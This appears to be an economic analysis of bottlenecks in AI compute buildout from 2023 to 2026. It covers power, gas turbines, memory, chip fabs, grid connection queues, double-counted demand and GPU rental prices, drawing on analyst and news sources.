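Some problems appeared only after the equipment arrived. At Colossus 1, the GPUs' demand for power jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out the shafts of gas turbines, so xAI had to add 150 MW of Tesla batteries.

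Skilled workers are another limit, because gas engines need many of the same electricians as the data centre beside them. SemiAnalysis expects the industry to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Spending more can partly ease the shortage, since assembling electrical and cooling equipment in a factory cuts the hours licensed electricians work on site by about 85%. But the finished plant still needs transformers and switchgear, which other data centres are buying too.

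Buyers also have to wait for chips. When Musk announced Colossus 1, his plan to double its computing power depended on getting 50,000 of NVIDIA's newer H200s. At Colossus 2, xAI had the cooling in place but still had to raise the money for GPUs.

### Why a typical builder would be slower

Epoch AI (2025) estimated that a project the size of Colossus 1 usually takes about two years. It also found that build times for gigawatt-scale sites "can be 2 years or less", which describes the faster projects.

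Other companies can't easily copy xAI's shortcuts. xAI found an empty factory, a warehouse and a disused power station, all near Memphis. It also took much of the available rental equipment, which left far less for the next customer in a hurry. In September 2025 Solaris owned about 600 MW of turbines, of which around 400 MW served xAI. xAI also accounted for two-thirds of the 1,700 MW on Solaris's order book.

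Smaller developers also find it harder to raise money. Lenders want a tenant with a long contract, tenants want a credible timetable, and the timetable depends on equipment deposits that the developer needs the loan to pay. Holbrook and colleagues think xAI probably avoided this problem by using its shareholders' money. Large cloud companies can rely on their own balance sheets.

Published build times also leave out much of the work. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible or a permit shows construction, so its figures exclude the search for a site, the application for power and often the order for chips. Projects that never reach construction don't appear. In mid-2024 the Ohio utility AEP had 35 GW of requests for power, and 68% of them came from developers who didn't control any land.

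On-site power has a similar gap between orders and working sites. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI data centres, but expects only about 3 GW of US servers to be using on-site power by the end of 2026. Some of the turbines now for resale come from projects that failed.

The grid-powered sites on the list had an advantage that new projects lack. Pandey and colleagues say that the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 secured their electricity in 2022 and 2023, before the rush for power. Abilene's two-year schedule is therefore a poor guide for a developer applying for a grid connection today.

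## How long each input takes to expand

New AI compute in 2027 will depend on factories, power plants and grid connections that others began years earlier. The table gives a recent lead time for each and shows roughly how fast supply has grown. The memory figures are forecasts by Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, reported in Infobae's *Me parece genial que la gente experimente en casa* (2026). The grid figures come mostly from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Suppliers count in different units and few of the series go back to 2023, so the last column allows only loose comparisons.

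| Input | Lead time | Source and date | Growth in supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | usually 1–2 years; 8 months for Amazon's fastest, 122 days for Colossus 1 (in an existing factory) | Epoch AI, 2025; Patel, 2026 | server power at the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 |
| Advanced packaging line | shorter than for a chip factory (no figure in months) | Patel, 2026 | AI chip sales, in computing power, up about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
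| EUV tool | 12–18 months, then many months to rebuild and test | Epoch AI, 2025; Patel, 2026 | about 70 new tools in 2026, on top of 250–300 |
| Upgrade of an advanced logic fab | about 2 years | Epoch AI, 2025 | same chip sales as above |
| New advanced logic fab | 2–3 years to build, 4–5 with planning and permits | Patel, 2026; Epoch AI, 2025 | same chip sales as above |
| New memory fab | years to reach full output | Infobae, 2026 | plans allow 7.5% a year in 2026 and 2027 |
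| Gas turbine | up to 5 years for a new order, about 2 for a resold one | Holbrook and colleagues, 2026 | on-site power for about 3 GW of US servers by the end of 2026 |
| Grid connection for a power plant | median of 55 months | Works in Progress, data for 2023 | US electricity use almost flat from 2005 to 2023, now growing about 2% a year |

Transformers and other electrical components are also in short supply. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, cites reports that roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation, partly because of this shortage.

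Chip factories take longer to build than almost anything else in the table, yet chip supply has grown very fast, partly because each generation of chips is more powerful. If new chips are 44% faster each year, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, selling 2.5 times as much computing power each year takes only about 1.7 times as many chips. Chipmakers also moved capacity from phones and PCs to AI, which is much quicker than building a factory.

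Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have about 90% of the world memory market, and all three now put data-centre memory first. Suppose AI takes 20 of every 100 memory wafers and total output grows by 7.5%, to 107.5. If other customers still get 80, AI's supply rises from 20 to 27.5, or 38%. Once AI takes half the wafers, the same expansion gives it only 15% more. AI buyers can therefore get rapid growth from a slow-growing industry for a few years, until they make up most of the market.

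### What higher prices have bought

Memory gives the clearest estimate of supply elasticity. Altman told a conference in November 2026 that the price of DRAM, the type of memory that HBM stacks, had gone up perhaps five- or sevenfold, though he said he didn't know the exact figure (Infobae, *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM*, 2026). Dividing planned output growth of 7.5% by a price rise of 400% to 600% gives a one-year elasticity of about 0.01 to 0.02. Even this is probably too high, because memory makers would have added some output at the old price.

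PJM runs the country's largest power grid, in the eastern United States, and holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The auction's cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and in 2025 PJM still couldn't buy enough capacity to meet its projected demand. Meanwhile, many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting five years or more to connect to its grid. Works in Progress says connecting 30% of them would have cut the auction's cost by 63%.

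Texas shows how much capacity can be added over a longer period. Its grid, run by ERCOT, had almost no batteries in 2020 and 8.6 GW of them by October 2025, and peak solar output rose from 4 GW to nearly 30 GW. Developers built the batteries largely because solar power had made electricity cheap at midday and relatively expensive in the evening. ERCOT also lets a new plant connect before the surrounding grid has been strengthened, provided the plant switches off when lines are full. Other US grids offer this too, but developers have chosen the slower kind of connection for 87% of the capacity in those grids' queues, because only that kind qualifies for payments like PJM's. Falling battery costs and tax credits also helped, so not all of the growth in Texas was a response to electricity prices.

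Extra money has mainly changed who gets gas turbines. The buyer who paid 46% more to take over another buyer's place in the queue got turbines years sooner, but the factory made no more of them. Patel says Google is already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, which should do more to increase supply because manufacturers can plan around them.

EUV tools are unusual because ASML hasn't charged a scarcity price for them. A tool is projected to cost $400 million by 2028, up from about $150 million, but Patel says ASML has never raised the price by more than the machine improved. So nobody can measure how ASML's output would respond to a scarcity price. ASML expands in line with its order book, and its suppliers don't get the profits that a shortage would normally bring them.

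### Why suppliers hold back

A factory that opens after today's shortage ends gains very little from it. Suppose a memory fab costs $20 billion, runs for five years, and earns $8 billion a year in a shortage or $1 billion a year in a glut. Suppose also that the current shortage will last three more years and nobody knows what happens after that.

If the fab could open tomorrow, it would earn $24 billion in those three years and pay for itself whatever came next. But if it takes three years to build, it misses all of them. It then has to earn an average of $4 billion a year afterwards, and the owner breaks even only if the chance of a continued shortage, p, satisfies

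8p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4, so p = 3/7, or about 43%

Doubling this year's memory price would double the income of a fab that opens tomorrow, but it would not strengthen the case for building one that opens after the shortage, unless it changed the owner's expectations for those later years.

Memory makers have reason to be cautious about expanding, because they lost heavily in the 2023 slump after expanding in an earlier boom. Long contracts can reduce their risk, and Samsung and SK Hynix have signed several with cloud companies and with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. However, the contracts have to cover the years after a new fab starts shipping. Micron says customers have committed to more than 75% of its shipments for fiscal 2027, but a fab it starts now won't ship anything that year. SK Hynix is in a better position to build because it is booked through 2029, according to TechRadar's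 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

Caution also builds up along the supply chain. Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they need, NVIDIA plans for a bit less, and the companies further down plan for even less, in some cases half. If four companies in a row each build only 10% less than their customer asks for, the last one builds for about 66% of the original demand.

Several of these companies have no competitor that could make up a shortfall. Each EUV tool needs a light source from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML owns, and about 18 precision mirrors, which come mainly from the German firm Carl Zeiss. Making 65 tools a year therefore takes about 1,200 mirrors, and ASML's tentative plan for 105 to 110 tools in 2028 would take 1,900 or more. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and they are too specialised to replace or add to quickly.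 He says Zeiss hadn't tried to expand much as of March 2026. ASML has raised its plans since then, so Zeiss has presumably had to do the same.

### A year of waiting for every tenfold

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that lead times would soon slow the growth of AI companies' compute. Its argument starts with investors' reluctance to multiply their spending a thousandfold at once. The second phase of Colossus 1 took nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion, and any mistake about the returns would be enormous. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to increase their spending in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next, which takes longer as the stages get bigger.

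| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new advanced fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

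Lead time grows from nothing to four or five years as scale rises from $30 million to $300 billion, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

A simple model gets close to that result. A 2.2-fold step takes one year at the start. After X tenfold increases it takes 1 + aX years, where a is the lead time that each tenfold adds, in years. A tenfold increase is about 2.92 such steps, and adding up the lengthening steps gives

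years needed = 2.92 × (X + a·X²/2)

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion makes X about 1.82.

| Lead time added per tenfold | Date of $1 trillion | Yearly growth on reaching $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| none | late 2030 | 2.2-fold |
| 4 months | mid-2032 | 1.8-fold |
| 8 months | early 2034 | 1.6-fold |
| 12 months | late 2035 | 1.5-fold |

The middle rows matter because Epoch AI was unsure of the figure. It uses a year in most of the article, but writes in the closing caveat that the true effect might be "4 months instead of 8 months". That difference alone moves the date by more than a year and a half.

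Epoch AI applied this only to a company's total compute. It thought developers could still increase the compute in their training runs fivefold a year until 2026 or 2027 by giving training a larger share of that total.

Companies don't appear to have slowed their building since then. The 12-month version predicts twofold growth in its first year, which is hard to tell apart from 2.2-fold, but OpenAI's capacity tripled during 2025. Colossus 2 was also built much faster than Epoch AI's table predicts. The table gives a lead time of two to three years for a cost of $10–30 billion. At $44 billion a gigawatt, Colossus 2 has cost about $55 billion, and xAI got it to 1,246 MW within about 20 months of buying the warehouse.

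The assumption that investors would wait seems to have been wrong. Google paid deposits on turbines for 2028 while it was still installing capacity for 2026, and Patel says the big cloud companies' 2026 budgets also include construction for 2027. A company that orders three years ahead every year can grow as fast as its suppliers can manage, so a long lead time makes its forecasts riskier without slowing its growth.

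Anthropic behaved more as Epoch AI expected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held back from big commitments in case revenue fell short, and by March 2026 Patel thought the company would have to turn to providers it had previously avoided. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was cautious because it had underestimated demand, but OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source.

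Still, OpenAI's own plans show growth slowing as Epoch AI predicted, only later. The company plans to have about 30 GW by 2030. If its "low double-digit" target for 2027 means 12 GW, its capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year until then and less than 1.4-fold a year afterwards. Thirty gigawatts would cost roughly $0.6 to $1.3 trillion, depending on what OpenAI counts, so the total would reach a trillion dollars at about the date in the table's first row. The plan comes from a memo meant to impress investors. New fabs would have to supply most of the growth after 2027, so Epoch AI's longest lead time hasn't had a real test yet.

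### Counting the same demand twice

Suppliers have to guess how many of their orders are real when they decide how much to build. On 16 November 2026 Altman said that many companies now make chips and talk to the same silicon suppliers, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) adds that Altman still expects demand for compute to keep growing over the long term, but was worried about timing.

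Memory makers can easily overestimate demand, even when each customer's forecast is reasonable. Suppose an AI company wants 10 GW of chips, and three chipmakers each expect to win half the order. Each asks a memory maker for 5 GW's worth of HBM, so the memory maker sees 15 GW of demand. Altman said this was less of a problem when the industry had basically one chip supplier, because anyone adding up wafer demand could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to buy. His remarks appear in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.

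Altman has his own reasons to say this. He buys a lot of memory, and a supplier who thinks demand is inflated may accept a lower price. Dobler (2026), in *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*, reports that Altman gave Samsung's managers the same message about memory during a visit widely seen as an attempt to secure more of it.

OpenAI's conflicting targets have added to the confusion. In October 2025 it announced plans with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed at 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to IBTimes UK's *'RAM Altman' Fires Back!*. At Patel's figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips, that is enough for about 64 GW of new capacity every year. This is more than the gigawatt a week that Altman wants in 2030 and about twice the total capacity OpenAI plans to have by then, according to its memo, so a memory maker that built for the wafer target would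 need many other customers.

Forecasts of the memory shortage differ widely. Counterpoint thinks output has to grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to end the shortage. With growth of 7.5%, output at the end of 2027 would be about 8% below that level. Nikkei Asia estimates that the main manufacturers will be able to meet only 60% of demand by then (also reported in Infobae). Some of the gap between 8% and 40% could come from different definitions, or from double counting if several customers have placed orders for the same data centres.

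Grid queues have the same problem in a worse form, since joining one costs little. Some developers apply before they have a customer, and some apply in several places for one project. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the US connection requests they have made since 2000. In October 2025, data centres were asking ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 143.5 GW, while the grid's record peak was 85.9 GW. If developers withdrew 72% of that request, about 40 GW would remain, though the rate for data centres may be quite different. In one year Texas approved just over 1 GW, and at that pace the full queue would take more than a century to clear.

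Connection requests may have risen even faster in Britain, from 41 to 125 GW in less than a year by one unconfirmed count. If the extra 84 GW were all for AI data centres, building and equipping them could cost as much as $3.7 trillion at $44 billion a gigawatt, which is more than three and a half years of global AI capex at the 2026 rate. Most of that 84 GW can't be real near-term demand.

These phantom requests also slow down the real ones. A US grid operator studies how each project would affect the network at peak demand, quotes the developer a price for the upgrades, and adds those upgrades to the model it uses for the next project. When a developer drops out, the operator may have to redo the later studies. One restudy raised the bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running. Developers who can't predict their cost or their wait have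 a reason to file more speculative requests, which lengthens the queue again.

Grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that the developer controls some land, and they study projects in groups so that one withdrawal does less damage. The backlog has kept growing anyway. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, on the grounds that developers know better than any scoring system which of their projects will get built.

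## What companies reported as scarce, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders have to guess which AI shortages are real, because they mostly hear about them from companies that suffer from them or sell the remedy. Memory makers and grid operators have a similar problem when they decide whether to expand, because they have to guess which requests are real. In the usual history based on company statements, advanced packaging held back AI chips in 2023 and 2024, then in 2025 chips became easier to get and power ran short. That history became harder to defend in 2026, when analysts reported a shortage of silicon in March and data centre delays in autumn.

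### Packaging, 2023 and 2024

Epoch AI's August 2024 study named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the limits on chip production at the time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), also lists packaging among the constraints since ChatGPT's launch, but doesn't say when it was one. When Microsoft presented its AI chip, Maia, in November 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella explained the chip's liquid cooling by saying that AI's power demands called for infrastructure unlike that of other clouds, according to Fortune (2023). He was not describing a shortage of electricity.

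Epoch AI has estimated how many H100s and H200s, NVIDIA's main AI chips of the period, buyers received in each quarter:

| Quarter | Chips sold | Change from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 32,000 | |
| Q1 2023 | 57,000 | +24,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 151,000 | +94,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 260,000 | +109,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 422,000 | +163,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 551,000 | +128,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 649,000 | +98,000 |
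| Q3 2024 | 791,000 | +143,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 681,000 | −110,000 |

Sales rose 13-fold in the year to the end of 2023 despite a shortage of packaging. From spring 2023 to autumn 2024, they rose by between 94,000 and 163,000 chips each quarter. That is roughly what would happen if suppliers added capacity at a steady pace and NVIDIA sold everything they could make. The counts can't show whether packaging or memory limited growth, since every GPU needs both. The fall at the end of 2024 came as NVIDIA switched to its next generation, Blackwell.

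These counts are uncertain too. Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's revenue among its chips, then divides each chip's share by its estimated price to get the number of units. If the average H100 sold for $30,000 in late 2023 instead of the assumed $25,000, the estimate of 422,000 falls to about 352,000.

Across all AI chips, the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, by Epoch AI's count. Much of the 2023 surge came from a change of product. Adding up the chips in Epoch AI's table gives about 277,000 units in the last quarter of 2022 and 869,000 a year later, a threefold rise. The average chip also became nearly twice as powerful, because buyers moved from the A100 to the H100. (Google's figures for late 2022 are incomplete, so the real growth was probably a little lower.)

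The slowdown from sixfold to 2.5-fold therefore came at the start of 2024, well before executives began to blame power.

### Microsoft's chips without power, 2025

At the end of October 2025, Nadella was asked on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman about a possible compute surplus within two or three years, Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports. He answered that the biggest problem was power. Without it, he said, there could be "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and this was his problem at the time.

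In the rest of the answer, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said more specifically that he lacked "warm shells", meaning empty buildings that already have power and the other necessities. He said the difficulty was finishing buildings fast enough close to power. Microsoft could have had this problem even in a country with plenty of electricity.

Microsoft may even have contributed to the problem by slowing data-centre construction earlier in 2025. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that it did so because it lacked power. But the remark would also fit a slowdown caused by doubts about demand, which would still have left Microsoft short of finished buildings by October.

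Some chips in a fleet growing this fast would also normally be waiting to start work. Suppose cumulative sales grow 2.5-fold a year and each chip takes six months to go from sale to operation. Only the chips sold at least six months ago are running, which is 1 ÷ √2.5, or 63% of the total. The other 37% are in storage, in transit or awaiting tests in data centers. Epoch AI's guess is that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, which at the same growth rate corresponds to a delay of about three to seven months. A delay of that length could occur without a power shortage. Nadella presumably meant that Microsoft's wait was longer than usual, but he didn't say how long it was or how many chips were waiting.

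xAI had almost the opposite problem at about the same time, with cooling ready at Colossus 2 before it had the money for the GPUs.

Global chip sales don't show a power limit in 2025. Chips sold that year added 2.7 times as much compute as those sold in 2024, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. The weak signs of a slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

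Chip sales would fall only some time after a shortage of buildings began, because a company first leaves chips idle and then orders fewer. The delay shouldn't be very long, because the largest cloud companies buy servers only months before a site opens, as 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg column. A severe shortage of buildings in 2025 should therefore have begun to show in sales by mid-2026.

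### Wafers and memory, early 2026

On 12 March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". They argued that the big cloud companies would spend even more if they could get the chips, and that both advanced logic wafers and memory were in short supply.

The logic shortage is in N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Phones and PCs took most of its output until 2026, when all the main AI chip families began moving to it, including NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. SemiAnalysis's model puts AI's share of N3 wafers at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't respond quickly because it must build cleanrooms before installing tools. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI buildout began in late 2022. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two more years.

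Smartphone production was the main source of N3 wafers that could be shifted to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that shifting a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. Each is equivalent to nearly nine H100s, so together they would provide about 6 million H100-equivalents, close to a third of all the AI compute sold through 2025. They would need only about 2 GW of server power.

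They would also need memory, which is harder to move from one use to another. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would release DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. The same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand if memory makers used them for HBM. The makers also had little reason to switch, because ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts.

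Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was still tight but easing. They explained that TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expected to have, since any extra packaging lines would sit idle. If N3 wafers suddenly became plentiful, packaging might limit supply again, although NVIDIA and others can send some of this work to companies such as Amkor. In June, however, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described memory and packaging bottlenecks as growing.

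The case for silicon as the single limit is also weaker than the headline suggests. The article lists data centres and power among the other major constraints and says the constraints have shifted over time.

### Late data centres, 2026

Less than three weeks before that article, the data firm Sightline Climate had warned that 30 to 50% of the large data centres due worldwide in 2026 could be late. According to Latitude Media, at least 16 GW was due and only 5 GW was under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) says the remaining 11 GW showed no sign of building work and that a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. With builds that long, nearly 70% of the capacity would be late, more than Sightline estimated.

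Newspapers and websites turned this into a claim that half of US capacity for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reply in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline seems to track mainly large, publicly announced projects, many from developers with no financing, equipment or grid connection. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

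Knuhtsen and colleagues cite their prediction that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026 as proof of their accuracy. The prediction matches CoreWeave's own guidance, but the year was only half over, so nobody yet knew whether CoreWeave would reach that figure.

A count of delays also depends on how ambitious the original dates were, and it gives short and long delays equal weight. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 MW within four months and took ten or eleven, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast. They estimate that Oracle's New Mexico campus has slipped by about two years, from 2027 to 2029, because it has no gas pipeline. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images from the analytics firm SynMax suggested delays at about 40% of sites, but the companies involved denied it.

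Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), published in May, projects that about 60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next year will open on time, compared with a historical rate of 72%. For capacity scheduled over the next two years, it projects about 50%, which isn't comparable with the 72% because schedules two years out have always slipped more. The rest may open late. Goldman Sachs is nonetheless the usual source for the claim that half of planned capacity won't arrive, and The Week (2026) wrote in October that only 50% may come to fruition in the near term.

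Even after this discount, Goldman expected US data centre capacity to more than double, from about 45 GW at the end of 2025 to 95 GW at the end of 2027. The article calls the yearly additions behind this forecast "scheduled", but they seem to include the discount already. The 13.6 GW for 2026 nearly equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW that Goldman expected in the other three after allowing for delays.

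CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* reports that in October Goldman raised its forecast of US data center capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 GW to 64 GW and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 GW to 90 GW. Goldman called the outlook largely unchanged, but the additions it forecast for each year changed. If capacity at the end of 2025 was 45 GW, forecast additions rose from about 14 to 19 GW for 2026 and fell from about 36 to 26 GW for 2027.

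The lower figure for 2027 is close to an independent estimate. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* says the research firm IIR Energy expected about 37 GW to open in 2027, but that builders had not begun clearing land for 20 GW of it by 4 August 2026. The median project takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, so those sites would normally open in 2028. SynMax expected completions in the low 20s of gigawatts.

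### Chips against buildings

A rough calculation can test whether buildings really fell behind chips. Suppose AI took half of the 6.4 GW of data-centre capacity that opened in the United States in 2024. New AI compute was 2.7 times as large in 2025 and is assumed to grow 2.5-fold a year after that. Chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so the power for each year's new chips grows 1.9-fold in 2025 and about 1.8-fold a year afterwards. If the United States keeps the same share of the world's new chips, the needs compare with Goldman's figures like this:

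| Year | New US capacity | New AI chips' need | Share of new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.4 GW | 3.2 GW | 50% (assumed) |
| 2025 | 8.5 GW | 6.2 GW | 73% |
| 2026, October forecast | 19 GW | 11 GW | 58% |
| 2027, October forecast | 26 GW | 20 GW | 76% |

On these figures, buildings became tighter in 2025, eased in 2026 and tighten again in 2027. That roughly matches what people were saying. Nadella was short of buildings in late 2025, SemiAnalysis was worried about wafers in early 2026, and investors were worried about sites for 2027. But the pattern depends on the forecast. With Goldman's May forecast, AI would need 81% of the new capacity in 2026 and 54% in 2027, so 2026 becomes the tightest year and 2027 looks comfortable. If SynMax is right about 2027, AI would need about 90% of that year's new capacity.

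The reports from autumn 2026 don't agree on one scarce input either. In *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) blames the delays on slow permits and shortages of equipment and labour. Bryant's column, as 卜 summarizes it, cites Morgan Stanley analysts who think the industry is making more semiconductors than it has places for. Based on their forecast of chip sales, the analysts expect US developers to have about a third less power than they need by 2028.

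But memory was still scarce. SK Hynix's finance chief told investors in October that supply would stay short through 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Both reports can be true because customers book memory years ahead for sites that haven't been built, and phone and PC makers want it too. If those sites keep getting delayed, though, AI companies will probably eventually try to postpone their memory orders.

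Broadcom's figures showed no sign of that. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, and the total computing power of those it shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. By comparison, sales of all AI chips would grow about 26% in a quarter at the trend rate of 2.5-fold a year.

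Broadcom could double its shipments while smaller buyers went short of wafers, because TSMC decides who gets them in a shortage and was favouring AI customers. The doubling therefore doesn't show that the wafer shortage was over. Chiam and colleagues' estimate for phones implies about 14 TPUs per N3 wafer, so 800,000 TPUs would use about 58,000 wafers. Over a year, that would be about half of what phone makers were due to get. Broadcom's customers also kept taking delivery while analysts warned that there would be nowhere to put the chips.

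Packaging and memory limited chip supply in 2023 and 2024, and a shortage of powered buildings limited Microsoft in late 2025. In early 2026 wafers and memory were probably the tighter limit for the industry as a whole, which would be a move back to chips. By autumn some companies were short of memory while others were short of buildings, so the evidence doesn't support a single move from packaging to power. From 2024 on, total sales of compute grew fairly steadily, by about 2.5-fold a year, which fits several inputs being close to limiting growth better than a series of separate bottlenecks.

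### Who gains from a reported shortage

Chip sellers benefit when buyers think chips are scarce. A memory maker that has sold out can demand long contracts and prepayment of 25 to 30%. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's finance chief told investors in September about plans for more than 20 GW of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Hearing about such plans encourages other customers to order early. Late data centres are bad for most chip sellers, but *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) describes how SambaNova uses the delays to sell air-cooled racks that fit in buildings telecom companies already have.

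Utilities can use a forecast power shortage to argue for new plants and lines, on which US regulators generally let them earn a return. Reports of scarcity help cloud companies and AI developers in other ways. Investors learned from Nadella's reply to a question about a glut that Microsoft had more demand than it could serve. OpenAI was meanwhile urging the US government to expand electricity generation, as TechRadar noted. Banks want to finance the solution. In a paper that also advertised its ability to provide capital, Goldman Sachs (2025) wrote that slow growth in power supply was "stifling AI development".

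Analysts sell data about shortages and benefit commercially from disagreement. SemiAnalysis's rebuttal promotes its own data-centre model, and Sightline Climate and SynMax also sell such data. These interests don't make their claims false. SemiAnalysis's customers would notice if its forecasts kept failing, and its article lists several delays that developers would rather not discuss.

Companies' interests affect what they leave out more than what they report. Executives have little reason to mention inputs their companies have plenty of, so public complaints can't show which inputs aren't limiting AI scaling. When a company complains of a shortage, it usually means it can't get enough at a price it is willing to pay. Suppliers can also be sincerely wrong about how much demand they face, as Altman's warning about duplicate orders suggests.

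Companies' spending is better evidence of scarcity than their statements, but it can also be ambiguous. 卜 reports that NVIDIA has given a $105 billion guarantee to back OpenAI's lease payments to SB Energy, a SoftBank company. SB Energy has contracts for 8.8 GW of computing sites, of which very little is under construction and nothing is running. NVIDIA will lose money if OpenAI can't pay, so it presumably believes that a lack of finished sites could reduce its chip sales. But a site needs a guarantee from NVIDIA when lenders doubt the tenant, not when it lacks electricity, which would make capital the scarce input.

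## What prices say is scarce

Prices are better evidence of scarcity than companies' statements, as long as the reader knows what goes into the prices. A buyer who pays double for memory has given up money to get it, while a company can exaggerate a shortage without spending anything.

A price can include the cost of making one more unit, the extra margin that a seller with few competitors can charge at any time, and a premium that appears when buyers want more than suppliers can make. Only the premium is evidence of scarcity. When it is present, the price rises well above production cost and stays there.

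The premium can also be hidden. If a band's $60 tickets sell out in ten minutes, the shortage shows up in the queue and on resale sites, while the official price stays the same. Many AI inputs work this way, so a flat price doesn't mean there is plenty of them. Some GPU clouds keep their listed prices fixed until they have nothing left to rent, memory makers agree some prices a year ahead, and regulators base many electricity tariffs on average cost.

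### What it costs to rent a GPU

A GPU's rent is the price of finished compute, including the chip, memory, building, power and financing. A lasting rise means compute as a whole is scarce, but it doesn't show which input is scarce.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. The figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

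SemiAnalysis' broader index, which mixes hourly and contract prices, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 over the same months, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Hourly rental without a contract cost $2.20 to $3.00 from October to January and was sold out from February. Providers set hourly prices by hand and rarely change them, so they ran out of GPUs before their prices changed.

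Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to figures from Ornn, a trading platform for compute, reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H200 cost $4.56 and the newer B200 $6.75. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated from Ornn's data that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

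These series disagree about the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis's contract price rose while H100 and B200 rents in Ornn's data fell. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) describes how the Ornn rents dropped to about 23% below their January level before recovering in spring. The contract price is probably the better guide, because most GPU rental by value happens under contract and Ornn's hourly price can move by a third within a month.

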